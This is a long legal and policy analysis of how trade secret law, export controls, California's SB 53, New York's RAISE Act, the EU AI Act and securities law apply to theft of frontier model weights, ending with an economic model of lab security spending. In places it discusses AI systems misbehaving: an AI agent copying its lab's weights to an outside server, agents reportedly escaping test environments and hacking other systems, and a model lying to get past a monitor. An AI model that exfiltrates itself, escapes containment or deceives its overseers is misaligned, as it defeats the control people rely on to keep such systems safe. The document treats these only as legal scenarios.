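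Whether a lab has broken its security promise depends largely on how it worded the promise. OpenAI mentions "multi-party approval" only as an example of an access control, in a list of protections that it calls non-exhaustive. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a month without approvals broke that framework. Any law that makes companies follow rules they write themselves has this weakness, because precise promises are easier to break. A lab's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer general descriptions, from which the public can learn little about whether the weights are safe.

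Labs can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers how it protects weights. If Anthropic breaks a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it therefore does not automatically breach its duty to comply with its SB 53 framework.

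SB 53 partly closes this gap by prohibiting a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the lab told the public in July that two people approved every request, knowing that the check was off, the statement could be unlawful even if the lab had promised the check only in a voluntary policy.

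The state relies mainly on reports from developers and their employees, and does not send inspectors. The law protects employees who disclose violations or serious dangers, so the lab could not lawfully punish a security engineer for reporting the missing approvals. This protection may be the most useful part of SB 53 for weight security, since an outsider would be unlikely to notice that an internal check was turned off.

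New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required protections that reduced the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if legislators amended it, and the amended law is much closer to California's. It requires developers to publish a framework but drops the requirement about sophisticated actors. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an oversight office, with staff who deal with AI developers full time, within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

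### Europe's "adequate" protection

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define that level precisely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's preamble explicitly mentions theft and securing model weights.

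The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains what a provider can do to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. Each signatory to the safety and security chapter must define a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who are not states, and any other attackers the company expects. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting weights, restricting the interfaces staff use to access them, and screening employees.

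An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. In the final version, each company sets its own goal, taking account of what its models can do. This avoids tying the law to a list that goes out of date, but leaves "adequate" without an agreed meaning. A lab could argue that it covers insiders because it defends against careless or unskilled ones. The Commission could reply that the insiders worth worrying about are those who can open the weights file, whom Anthropic's public standard leaves out. The phrase "other expected threat actors" raises a similar problem, since a lab that publicly warns of foreign spies would struggle to claim that it doesn't expect them.

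OpenAI's public list of protections closely follows the headings of the code's appendix, but it summarizes a fuller document. The Commission may therefore know OpenAI's Security Goal, which is not public.

The code sensibly exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Guarding such a model would do little for public safety, because a criminal could use the more capable open one. A lab's duty to guard a model can therefore end when another company publishes the weights of a more capable one.

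Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, order a provider to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

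If the lab in the example serves European customers, the month without approvals could now lead to a fine. The Commission would have to show that the lab's security was no longer adequate without the second approval, but not that anyone stole the weights. The lab could reply that its remaining defences were good enough. The case would be easiest to make if the lab had told the Commission that it relied on the second approval.

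### Three proposals in Congress

No American federal law sets a security level for weights in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require labs to meet any level of weight security. Its evaluations might still reveal that a lab's security is weak.

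Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator might ask about security before approving a release, but the weights would already exist by then, and a thief may have had months to copy them. A lab that kept its best model for internal use would not need approval, even though that model may be the one a state most wants to steal.

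The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see whether a lab had turned off an approval step. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This may not cover stolen models, because a model that attacks a hospital on a thief's instructions is doing what its user intended. Congress would need to specify whether the developer's or the user's intention matters. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

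*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST work with the national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would follow the existing system for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, where more dangerous material needs stronger containment. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. If the safeguards covered weight storage, the system would be much closer to a binding version of RAND's scale than anything now in American law. The agencies would also face the same problem as RAND in deciding which measures would stop a state from stealing the weights.

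### When a security claim is false

A lab can be liable for describing its security falsely even where no law requires it to have good security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they did. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

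The FTC has often used this power in data security cases. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have unlocked customers' meetings. Zoom settled and had to adopt a security programme and submit to outside assessments, but paid no fine. First cases typically end without a fine, because the FTC can generally fine a company only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule.

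The law is harder to apply to a false claim about the security of model weights. Zoom's customers cared about encryption because it protected their own conversations, but a customer who uses a model to edit letters may not mind who else has a copy of it. A bank that has adapted a model with its own confidential data, or a government department that chose the lab for its security, would have a better case that the claim mattered. The FTC could also act more easily on a specific false statement ("two people approve every request") than on a general one ("we take security seriously"), which courts often dismiss as promotional talk.

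Investors are more likely than customers to care about the weights themselves, because much of a lab's value may depend on being the only company with its model. Anthropic became subject to the rules for listed companies when it went public on 19 November 2026. The two most important kinds of investor claim arise under section 11 of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5. Section 11 lets investors who buy shares issued under a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, sue if it contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even if it did not know of the error. For later statements, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. That rule also covers sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI.

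The closest precedent concerns SolarWinds, a company whose software Russian hackers used to reach its customers' networks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in 2023, alleging that the company's website described strong password and access controls that its staff knew it lacked. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the claim about the website go ahead. The claim could cover a page written for customers because investors could read it too. A lab's safety policy or risk report could mislead investors in the same way. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court reached a final decision on the facts.

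Warnings can also mislead. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had discovered a privacy flaw in its social network and then told them that its risks had not materially changed. The court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A prospectus that warned only that hackers might steal the weights would therefore be a problem if the company knew that they already had. If the company did not know about the theft, the warning would probably not be misleading, but a flat statement that nobody had ever taken the weights could still create liability under section 11.

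Securities law can make a lab disclose weak security more readily than it can make the lab fix it, and disclosure is a strong defence against a claim that the lab misled investors. In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The policy recommends security close to SL4 for the industry at that threshold, but Anthropic concedes in its risk reports that it cannot yet stop the most capable attackers. An investor would have trouble arguing that Anthropic concealed this weakness.

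A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 also requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a flagship model's weights would almost certainly count as material, though the attorney general can delay the disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

California's rule on reporting stolen weights is narrower than the EU's. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a lab could lose a complete model to a foreign government without having to report it. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody is hurt. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that American law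 also treat unauthorised exfiltration as a critical safety incident in itself.

### Who looks inside

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the effect.

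METR has access comparable to a bank examiner's, but it can only publish its findings, whereas an examiner's agency can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's work has also concerned risks other than weight theft. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which predates this access, covered only Anthropic's analysis of automated research. Its closest work to weight security was a three-week test of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. A METR researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such a system might catch an AI agent copying the weights, but the test was not an attempt to steal them.

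OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which mostly study how models behave and how they work internally. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Neither company has announced that any of these assessors will test whether a spy could steal the weights.

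Some outsiders do examine the labs' security. OpenAI hires people to attack its systems, and it has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits. The certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, accountants test whether the company's stated controls worked over several months. They might well discover that the approval step was off for a month, if the lab had listed it as a control, but they would not learn whether an intelligence service could get around the step when it was on. The lab also pays the auditors and usually decides who may read the full report.

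Anthropic's policy also provides for a third-party review roughly once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer checks whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time and followed its own process, but not whether the weights are safe. A fuller review is required when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic has announced that it met that threshold, so its next report may need a fuller review. Those reviewers would see nearly all of the report, including the sections on weight security, but the policy calls for expertise in evaluating dangerous AI abilities, not in preventing theft.

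The EU AI Office is the only one of these outsiders with both a legal right to examine weight security and the power to punish a lab for neglecting it. Its known inquiries began with other issues. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes questions about how the two companies contain and test their models, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations within weeks. These could extend to weight security, because the code counts a model copying itself out of the lab as exfiltration. Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

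More inspection would create a risk of its own, because anyone who tests a lab's defences properly learns where they are weak. Villasenor's warning to Congress about a government database of security measures also applies to an inspector's notes. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a small non-profit than into the lab that the non-profit inspects. If METR or a new federal regulator began inspecting weight security, it would need to protect its findings almost as carefully as the lab protects the model.

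## How the three regimes treat the same theft, and where they conflict

Trade secret law, export control and security rules can all apply to one theft of weights, and the outcome depends heavily on who took the file and where it went. In the five cases below, an American lab has a large closed model whose weights qualify as a trade secret. The lab is publicly traded, sells access to the model in Europe, and has signed the EU's code of practice. The table reflects the law as of December 2026, when most exports of closed weights need no licence.

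| Case | Liable under trade secret law | Liable under US export rules | Consequence for the lab | Whom the lab must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer takes the weights to an American rival | The engineer, and the rival if it had reason to know | Usually nobody | A fine if it broke its published framework or its EU security duty | The EU, and investors if the loss is material; California only if someone dies or gets hurt |
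| A foreign intelligence service breaches the network | The hackers, though their government is probably immune | The hackers, if they needed a licence | The same | The same, but the US attorney general can delay the notice to investors |
| A thief posts stolen weights publicly | The thief, but few later downloaders | The thief, if he needed a licence; probably not later downloaders | The same, and it loses the trade secret | The same |
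| The weights leak from a foreign data centre or an outside evaluator | Anyone who knowingly takes them; the host or evaluator mainly for breach of contract | Anyone who takes them to another country without a required licence | The same, and it may lose the trade secret | The same, once it finds out |
| The lab's own AI agent moves the weights | Nobody, until a person knowingly uses them | Possibly the lab, if it needed a licence | The same, and possibly an export penalty | The EU and investors; California even if nobody gets hurt, if the model deceived the lab |

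The lab's fines barely vary because they depend on its own conduct before the theft. If it followed its published framework and its security was adequate, it owes no fine in the first four cases, whoever the thief was.

### Most effective against the mildest thief

Trade secret law works best when stolen weights go to an American rival, which is probably the least dangerous case for the public. The lab can easily take such a rival to court, and the rival has little reason to use the weights to attack, say, a hospital. The lab would still have to prove what the rival knew, which xAI failed to do against OpenAI. Export control adds almost no protection, because the weights stay in the country and the rival can share them with most foreign staff without a licence.

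A foreign intelligence service is more likely to break the export rules but far less likely to be punished for it. The licence rule for military intelligence covers the intelligence branches of armed forces, but China's Ministry of State Security, which American prosecutors have repeatedly linked to hacking, is a civilian agency. Unless another restriction applies, whether the theft breaks export law could depend on which ministry employs the hackers. The hackers will probably never stand trial either way. The difference matters more for an insider in California who sold them a password, because prosecutors might be able to add an export charge if the hackers worked for military intelligence but not if they worked for the Ministry of State Security.

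A thief who posts stolen weights online can also weaken the rules that protect other companies' models. The EU code exempts models less capable than a downloadable one, with no obvious exception for stolen weights, so a theft from one lab can relax its competitors' duties. The American export-control entry for closed weights, while it existed, similarly left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

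### Leaks from someone else's computers

Suppose a data centre in Ireland leaves a server open, and a stranger in Brazil downloads the weights knowing they have leaked. The stranger has misappropriated a trade secret. The data centre neither took the secret nor meant to reveal it, so it has more clearly broken its contract than misappropriated the secret. Cloud contracts usually cap what the provider owes, and a small non-profit evaluator that leaked a billion-dollar model could not pay for the loss, whatever its contract required.

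The lab itself exported the weights when it sent them to Ireland. That transfer needs no licence today, but the 2025 rule, since repealed, waived the licence only if the data centre was secure. A leak might have shown that it was not, and therefore that the transfer was illegal. The repeal removed one of the few ways a theft could have led to an export penalty for the victim.

California's law is lighter still on evaluators. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, but the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes giving the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation from its definition of "deploy". The exclusion is sensible because outside testing should come before release, but it means that an evaluator can have a copy of the weights before the public knows that the model exists.

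### When an AI agent moves the file

An AI agent that copies its lab's weights to a rented server has not misappropriated them, because the statute applies to a person who knows or has reason to know certain facts, and an AI system is not a legal person. Someone who finds the file and uses it, knowing that it got there by mistake, can be liable. If a competitor's agent took the weights, the competitor's liability would depend on what it instructed or knew. Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* calls court guidance on such liability uncertain and advises companies to examine what their agents may do. A lab that let an agent read and send the whole file might also have trouble proving that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret.

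A lab is more exposed to liability under export law when its own agent transfers the weights than when a hacker takes them. The agent is the lab's software and runs under the lab's accounts, so the transfer resembles backup software sending a file to the wrong country. The lab could argue that it neither chose the destination nor controlled the transfer. No court has decided this question, which matters only if the transfer needed a licence.

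### Who hears about it

California requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if someone is hurt as a result. A developer must also report when its model deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer may therefore have to report an agent that lied to get past a monitor but not the theft of the whole model. If it learns two years after a theft that the stolen copy helped to kill a hospital patient, it has 15 days from then to report the incident. The limit is 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

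New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, would have required developers to report theft, accidental release or escape of weights if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. The amended version adds California's condition of death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York kept a shorter deadline, and from January 2027 a developer must report within 72 hours to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

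The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, counted any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. According to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, the draft would require a federal report within 72 hours. Taken literally, the definition would include an employee who opened the file without the right approval and copied nothing. Legislators could avoid many trivial reports by requiring one only when someone copies a usable part of the weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

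### What none of the rules covers

Some gaps remain even if every company obeys the law after a theft:

- People harmed with a stolen model get no compensation from any of the three regimes. The trade secret claim belongs to the lab, and the fines go to governments.
- A company that only runs a stolen model takes on no duties under SB 53, which covers developers that trained a frontier model. It could strip out the safeguards without having to publish a framework.
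- No general American law sets a security level for the cloud hosts and evaluators that hold copies of the weights. They mostly have only the duties that the lab writes into its contracts.
- A foreign start-up that appears on no US government list can receive stolen weights without anyone having broken an export rule.
- A lab that never notices a theft breaks no American reporting rule, because the deadlines start only when it discovers the incident or has good reason to believe in one. Worse monitoring therefore leaves a lab with less to report.

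### Secrecy against disclosure

The regimes can also conflict, because safety laws require labs to describe how they manage dangerous models, while trade secret law gives them a reason to reveal as little as possible. SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute does not set out a procedure for challenging a redaction.

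Hattingh's *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) criticised this approach in bills from four states shortly before California enacted its own. Almost any internal detail can be a trade secret. If a rival could copy a new safety test after learning its basic idea, a lab could lawfully black out the whole test. Hattingh proposed that trade secrecy alone should never justify hiding what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to contest a redaction.

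A lab can reasonably object to publishing details of its weight security because thieves could read them too. Even Hattingh's exception would let it withhold details for reasons of public safety or national security. But the weaker a lab's defences are, the stronger its security reason to hide them, and the public can't tell whether it is being prudent or avoiding embarrassment. It would be better for the lab to give the details to an official in confidence, which doesn't end trade secret protection. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public records law. Federal law also shields employees from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

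A law that went further could face a constitutional challenge, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property. The Environmental Protection Agency could not freely reuse or reveal pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but it could do so with data it received without such a promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients, even though the tobacco companies had received no promise of secrecy. Hattingh fears that generous exemptions for AI companies now will make courts more likely to find that the companies had a right to expect secrecy.

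xAI has already tried the argument. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, reports that a federal court refused an injunction in March because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any secret. xAI has appealed. Musser advises legislators not to promise permanent secrecy, to offer companies a way to claim compensation, and to consider numerical standards that work without disclosure. That last idea suits weights well. A law could limit how much of the file can leave the lab's systems in a year and send an inspector to check. Publishing the result would tell a thief very little.

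### Foreign employees

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export, but a lab that responds by hiring only Americans may break anti-discrimination law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship or immigration status, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) points out that the export rules contain no hiring requirements, so they do not justify a "US citizens only" advertisement.

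Companies have faced discrimination claims over how they applied export controls to hiring. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) describes a settlement in which Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $37,008 after allegedly reserving 12 mechanics' jobs for citizens. General Motors paid $365,000 over allegations that it had made permanent residents show foreign passports. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, but a jurisdictional dispute stalled the case, and the department moved to drop it in early 2025.

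The conflict is smaller than these cases suggest, because the INA protects nearly the same people whom export law exempts from licences. Akin Gump's *DOJ Civil Rights Division Underscores Risk of Discrimination* says the INA protects citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and certain recent permanent residents. Export law treats all of them as US persons, who need no licence. An engineer on a work visa may need one. Covington explains that an employer can adopt a policy of never applying for licences, provided it announces the policy in the job advertisement and rejects the candidate because of the licence, not her citizenship. Title VII still protects her, and it also protects an American citizen born in China, whom export law treats like any other American.

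That solution depends on a licence requirement, and currently none applies to closed weights for most nationalities. The June order created one for two models, but it was lifted 18 days later. A lab that responded by reserving its jobs for citizens would have shut out refugees and permanent residents who needed no licence even while the order was in force.

The best solution is to vet people according to what they can access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, which chipmakers and defence contractors have used for decades to document who may see what. Under its proposal, most foreign employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists. People who work with unreleased models would have their foreign contacts examined more closely, and the few who could move the weights would face the most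 rigorous review, which would include their finances. A lab would do well to review Americans who could move the weights just as rigorously.

Two difficulties remain. If BIS restores a licence requirement for weights, there may be no exception for Chinese nationals, the largest group of elite AI researchers trained abroad. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. The second is a California law on background investigations. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee about the inquiry and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430, told the Senate that the law can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't hand a suspected spy its assessment of her. Just Security suggests that federal agencies do the most sensitive vetting and send the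 lab only a recommendation. An innocent employee would then lose the chance to correct a mistake, which the California law protects.

### Publication ends both protections

A lab that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection and takes the file out of most export control. The best argument for lifting export control on published weights is that restricting a file anyone can download burdens universities and honest companies without taking it from anyone who already has a copy.

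That defence is weaker for stolen weights, because the owner never agreed to publish them. BIS could adopt a rule that stolen weights never count as published. The rule would not recover the file, but it would bar American companies that knew the file was stolen from supplying it to organisations on BIS's lists. It would have to protect people who downloaded the file innocently, perhaps by applying only after the government had publicly identified the file as stolen.

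### Written records of weak security

When a lab tests its defences, it creates a record of their weaknesses that an opponent may later use in court. If the lab sues a rival over stolen weights, the rival can demand the lab's security audits and use them to argue that it never took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Investors who sue after a theft would want the same documents. SB 53's public-records exemption does not stop a court from ordering the lab to hand over its own copies.

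Companies often hire security consultants through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings confidential. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

Writing less down would usually be a mistake for a lab. Without logs, it could not show who copied the weights or even that it had restricted access to them. A record that the lab found a weakness in March and fixed it in April is evidence of care. *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets* (Sachdev, 2025) cites *Wwmap v. Midwifery* (2024), where a federal court in Florida accepted that measures can be reasonable even if they are imperfect or fail to stop the theft.

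A lab would find it hardest to explain a memo warning that any engineer could copy the whole model unnoticed, followed by a manager's refusal to buy an alarm. The memo should count against the lab, but managers who foresee this may stop commissioning tests. Congress could reduce that risk by barring private litigants from using reports that a lab prepares for a government inspector, while letting them prove the same weaknesses from logs and testimony. Labs could then invite tough inspections without creating evidence for their opponents, but a lab that ignored a report would be harder to hold to account.

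### Could a court use RAND's security levels?

No statute requires judges to consult RAND's levels when deciding whether a lab took reasonable measures, but an expert witness could bring the levels into a trial. Sachdev finds that courts have admitted expert evidence about how an industry protects its secrets. In *Houser v. Feldman* (2021), the measures that helped an owner get past an early challenge included following security protocols recommended by the National Institutes of Health. The legislative history of the Economic Espionage Act, quoted by IPWatchdog, says that reasonable measures in one field "may vary significantly" from those in another. A jury should therefore compare a frontier lab with other frontier labs.

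That comparison would probably make SL2 the starting point, because RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow the lower levels. A lab without multi-factor authentication or a secure log of access to its weights would struggle to explain why.

However, SL2 does not cover insiders, and insiders and their new employers are the usual defendants in trade secret cases. An engineer accused of taking the weights could argue that a lab at SL2 had no specific measures to stop insiders from stealing them. A court might expect a few of the cheaper SL3 measures, such as a short list of people who can copy the whole file and a second person's approval for each copy.

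Trade secret law is much less likely to require all of SL3. Sachdev cites *Brightview v. Teeters* (2020), in which a federal court in Maryland held that an owner need not have "the best security measures available". *Proofpoint v. Vade Secure* (2021) is the closest precedent for how a trial might treat the levels. A defence expert said the owner fell short of "best practices", and the owner asked the court to exclude that opinion because it set too high a standard. The court let the expert testify, noting that the expert had also called best practices "a step above reasonable measures". Under that approach, a jury could hear that a lab had not reached SL3 and still find its measures reasonable.

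The term "best practices" could cause confusion, because security engineers often use it for basic measures. Sachdev points to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts strong passwords and software updates as best practices. An expert who called SL2 "best practice" might lead a jury to think it is optional.

A lab's security level does not by itself determine whether its weights qualify as a trade secret. RAND's levels measure whether a thief would fail, while courts also look for signs that the owner treated the information as secret. The law firm McGuireWoods concludes from a recent case, *Superb Motors*, that passwords may not be enough without written agreements and clear confidentiality policies. Nevada, by contrast, presumes that an owner made reasonable efforts to protect secrecy if the owner visibly marked the information "Confidential" or "Private", and a defendant needs clear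 and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. A lab could therefore gain the presumption by labeling its weights file, even though the label would not make the file harder to steal.

### Would labs avoid the higher levels?

If courts began to use the levels, a lab might worry about claiming a high one. If it announced that it met SL3 and a thief got in through the one control it had not finished, the thief's lawyer would tell the jury that the lab had failed its own standard. The lawyer would have a weaker argument against a lab that had promised only "industry-standard security." Labs that adopt SL3 early also change what counts as industry practice, which makes it easier for a later court to expect SL3 of every lab.

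This gives labs more reason to avoid the SL3 label than to avoid its measures. A lab that meets most of SL3 has a stronger case that it took reasonable measures than one that stopped at SL2, because courts judge the precautions as a whole. It would also make little sense to leave a billion-dollar file easier to steal in order to improve the lab's position in a lawsuit over its theft. Labs are more likely to adopt SL3 controls without saying so. Outsiders could then no longer compare labs' security, and customers could not reward the more careful ones.

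A legislature could address this by adopting a presumption like Nevada's, but basing it on security measures instead of a confidentiality stamp. If a lab met SL2 and limited who could copy its weights, its measures would be presumed reasonable, and its failure to complete a higher level would not count against it. Someone would have to keep the list of SL2 measures current, or the presumption would soon protect labs with outdated defences.

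## How each regime changes what a lab spends on security

Moving up a security level costs a lab money and slows its research, so a lab will do it only if it expects to lose less from theft. A legal rule can change that calculation by changing how much the lab loses if a theft occurs or if it is caught with weak security. A simple model shows how large these changes might be and why some rules that sound tough would make little difference.

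### What the lab counts and what society counts

Let z be the amount a lab spends on protecting a model, p(z) the chance that someone steals the weights during the model's useful life, and L the lab's own loss if that happens. To minimize its total expected cost, z + p(z)L, the lab should keep spending until one more dollar of security would cut its expected loss by only a dollar.

Society would also count external harm, H, such as the damage to a hospital that a thief attacks with the model. It would minimise z + p(z)(L + H). Each dollar of security prevents more harm when H is counted, so the right amount to spend is higher.

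An invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be, though nobody has measured these quantities for a real lab. Suppose a lab that spends z million dollars on security has a probability p(z) = 0.2/(0.01z + 1) of losing its weights. If it spends nothing, the probability is 20 percent. The first $100 million halves that to 10 percent, and halving it again takes another $200 million.

With L also in millions, the lab's cost is lowest when (0.01z + 1)² = 0.002L. If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion, the right-hand side is 10, so the lab spends about $216 million and has a 6.3 percent chance of theft. If the theft would also do $45 billion of harm to other people, including that harm in L raises the right-hand side to 100. The lab should spend $900 million in that case, which would cut the risk to 2 percent.

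Spending $216 million on security rather than $900 million makes financial sense for the lab. The increase would cost it $684 million and reduce its own expected losses by only $216 million, leaving it about $468 million worse off. It would also reduce everyone else's expected losses by about $1.9 billion.

Legal rules change how much a lab expects to lose from a theft. If the lab could sue the thief after 60 percent of thefts and recover 60 percent of its loss L each time, it would recover an average of 36 percent of L per theft. If a regulator fined the lab $5 billion for each theft it heard about, but heard about only one in ten, the expected fine would be $500 million per theft.

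| Situation in the invented example | Loss the lab counts per theft | Spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts restore 36 percent of the loss | $3.2 billion | $153 million | 7.9% |
| No legal rule | $5 billion | $216 million | 6.3% |
| $5 billion fine after one theft in ten | $5.5 billion | $232 million | 6.0% |
| The lab bears all the harm | $50 billion | $900 million | 2.0% |

### Is 37 percent the most a firm should spend?

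The example's formula comes from the best-known model of security spending, which Gordon and Loeb published in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that a firm can push the chance as close to zero as it likes by spending enough. In the two families of formulas they analyzed, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

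The ceiling on security spending depends on the expected loss, not the value of the asset. The lab in the example has $5 billion at stake but an expected loss of $1 billion, so its ceiling is about $368 million. The lab spends 22 percent of its expected loss, and with this particular formula no firm would spend more than 25 percent.

The 37 percent figure does not hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, although many people quote it as a general rule. Gordon and Loeb had left the question open, and Willemson answered it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* with a counterexample in which a firm can remove a threat completely by spending a fixed sum. The best level of spending can then approach 50 percent of the expected loss. A slightly altered version meets all of the original conditions, and relaxing one technical condition about smoothness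 takes the figure close to 100 percent. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples by dropping the assumption that each dollar achieves less than the last.

Hausken's kind of case may well describe the highest security levels, because a sealed building with an isolated network gives little protection against a state until it is finished. Suppose the lab's only option beyond its $216 million were a $1 billion facility that cut the risk of theft from 6.3 to 1 percent. The lab would refuse to build it, because it would reduce the lab's expected losses by only about $266 million, although it would reduce society's by nearly $2.7 billion. A fine would have no effect until it raised the lab's stake to about $19 billion, when the lab would build the entire facility.

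Gordon and Loeb also showed that a firm should not necessarily spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because some of it may be too expensive to defend. A lab could apply the same reasoning to attackers. If a leading intelligence service would probably get in whatever the lab did, the lab might gain more by spending its next million dollars on keeping out criminals. That may be sensible for the lab, but this reasoning leaves out the harm a state could do to others with the stolen weights.

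As Willemson points out, there is no reason to think either of the original formulas describes a real security problem. The model also leaves out the possibility that better security deters some thieves by making an attack more expensive. The dollar figures here are therefore useful only for comparing rules.

### Trade secret law as a substitute for locks

An owner who can rely on the courts needs less security, and several scholars think this is the main purpose of trade secret law. In *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) describe a firm that spends money on two kinds of protection, one against theft and one against accidents and reverse engineering. A law against theft deters some thieves, which makes the firm's own defences against theft less useful, so it buys fewer of them.

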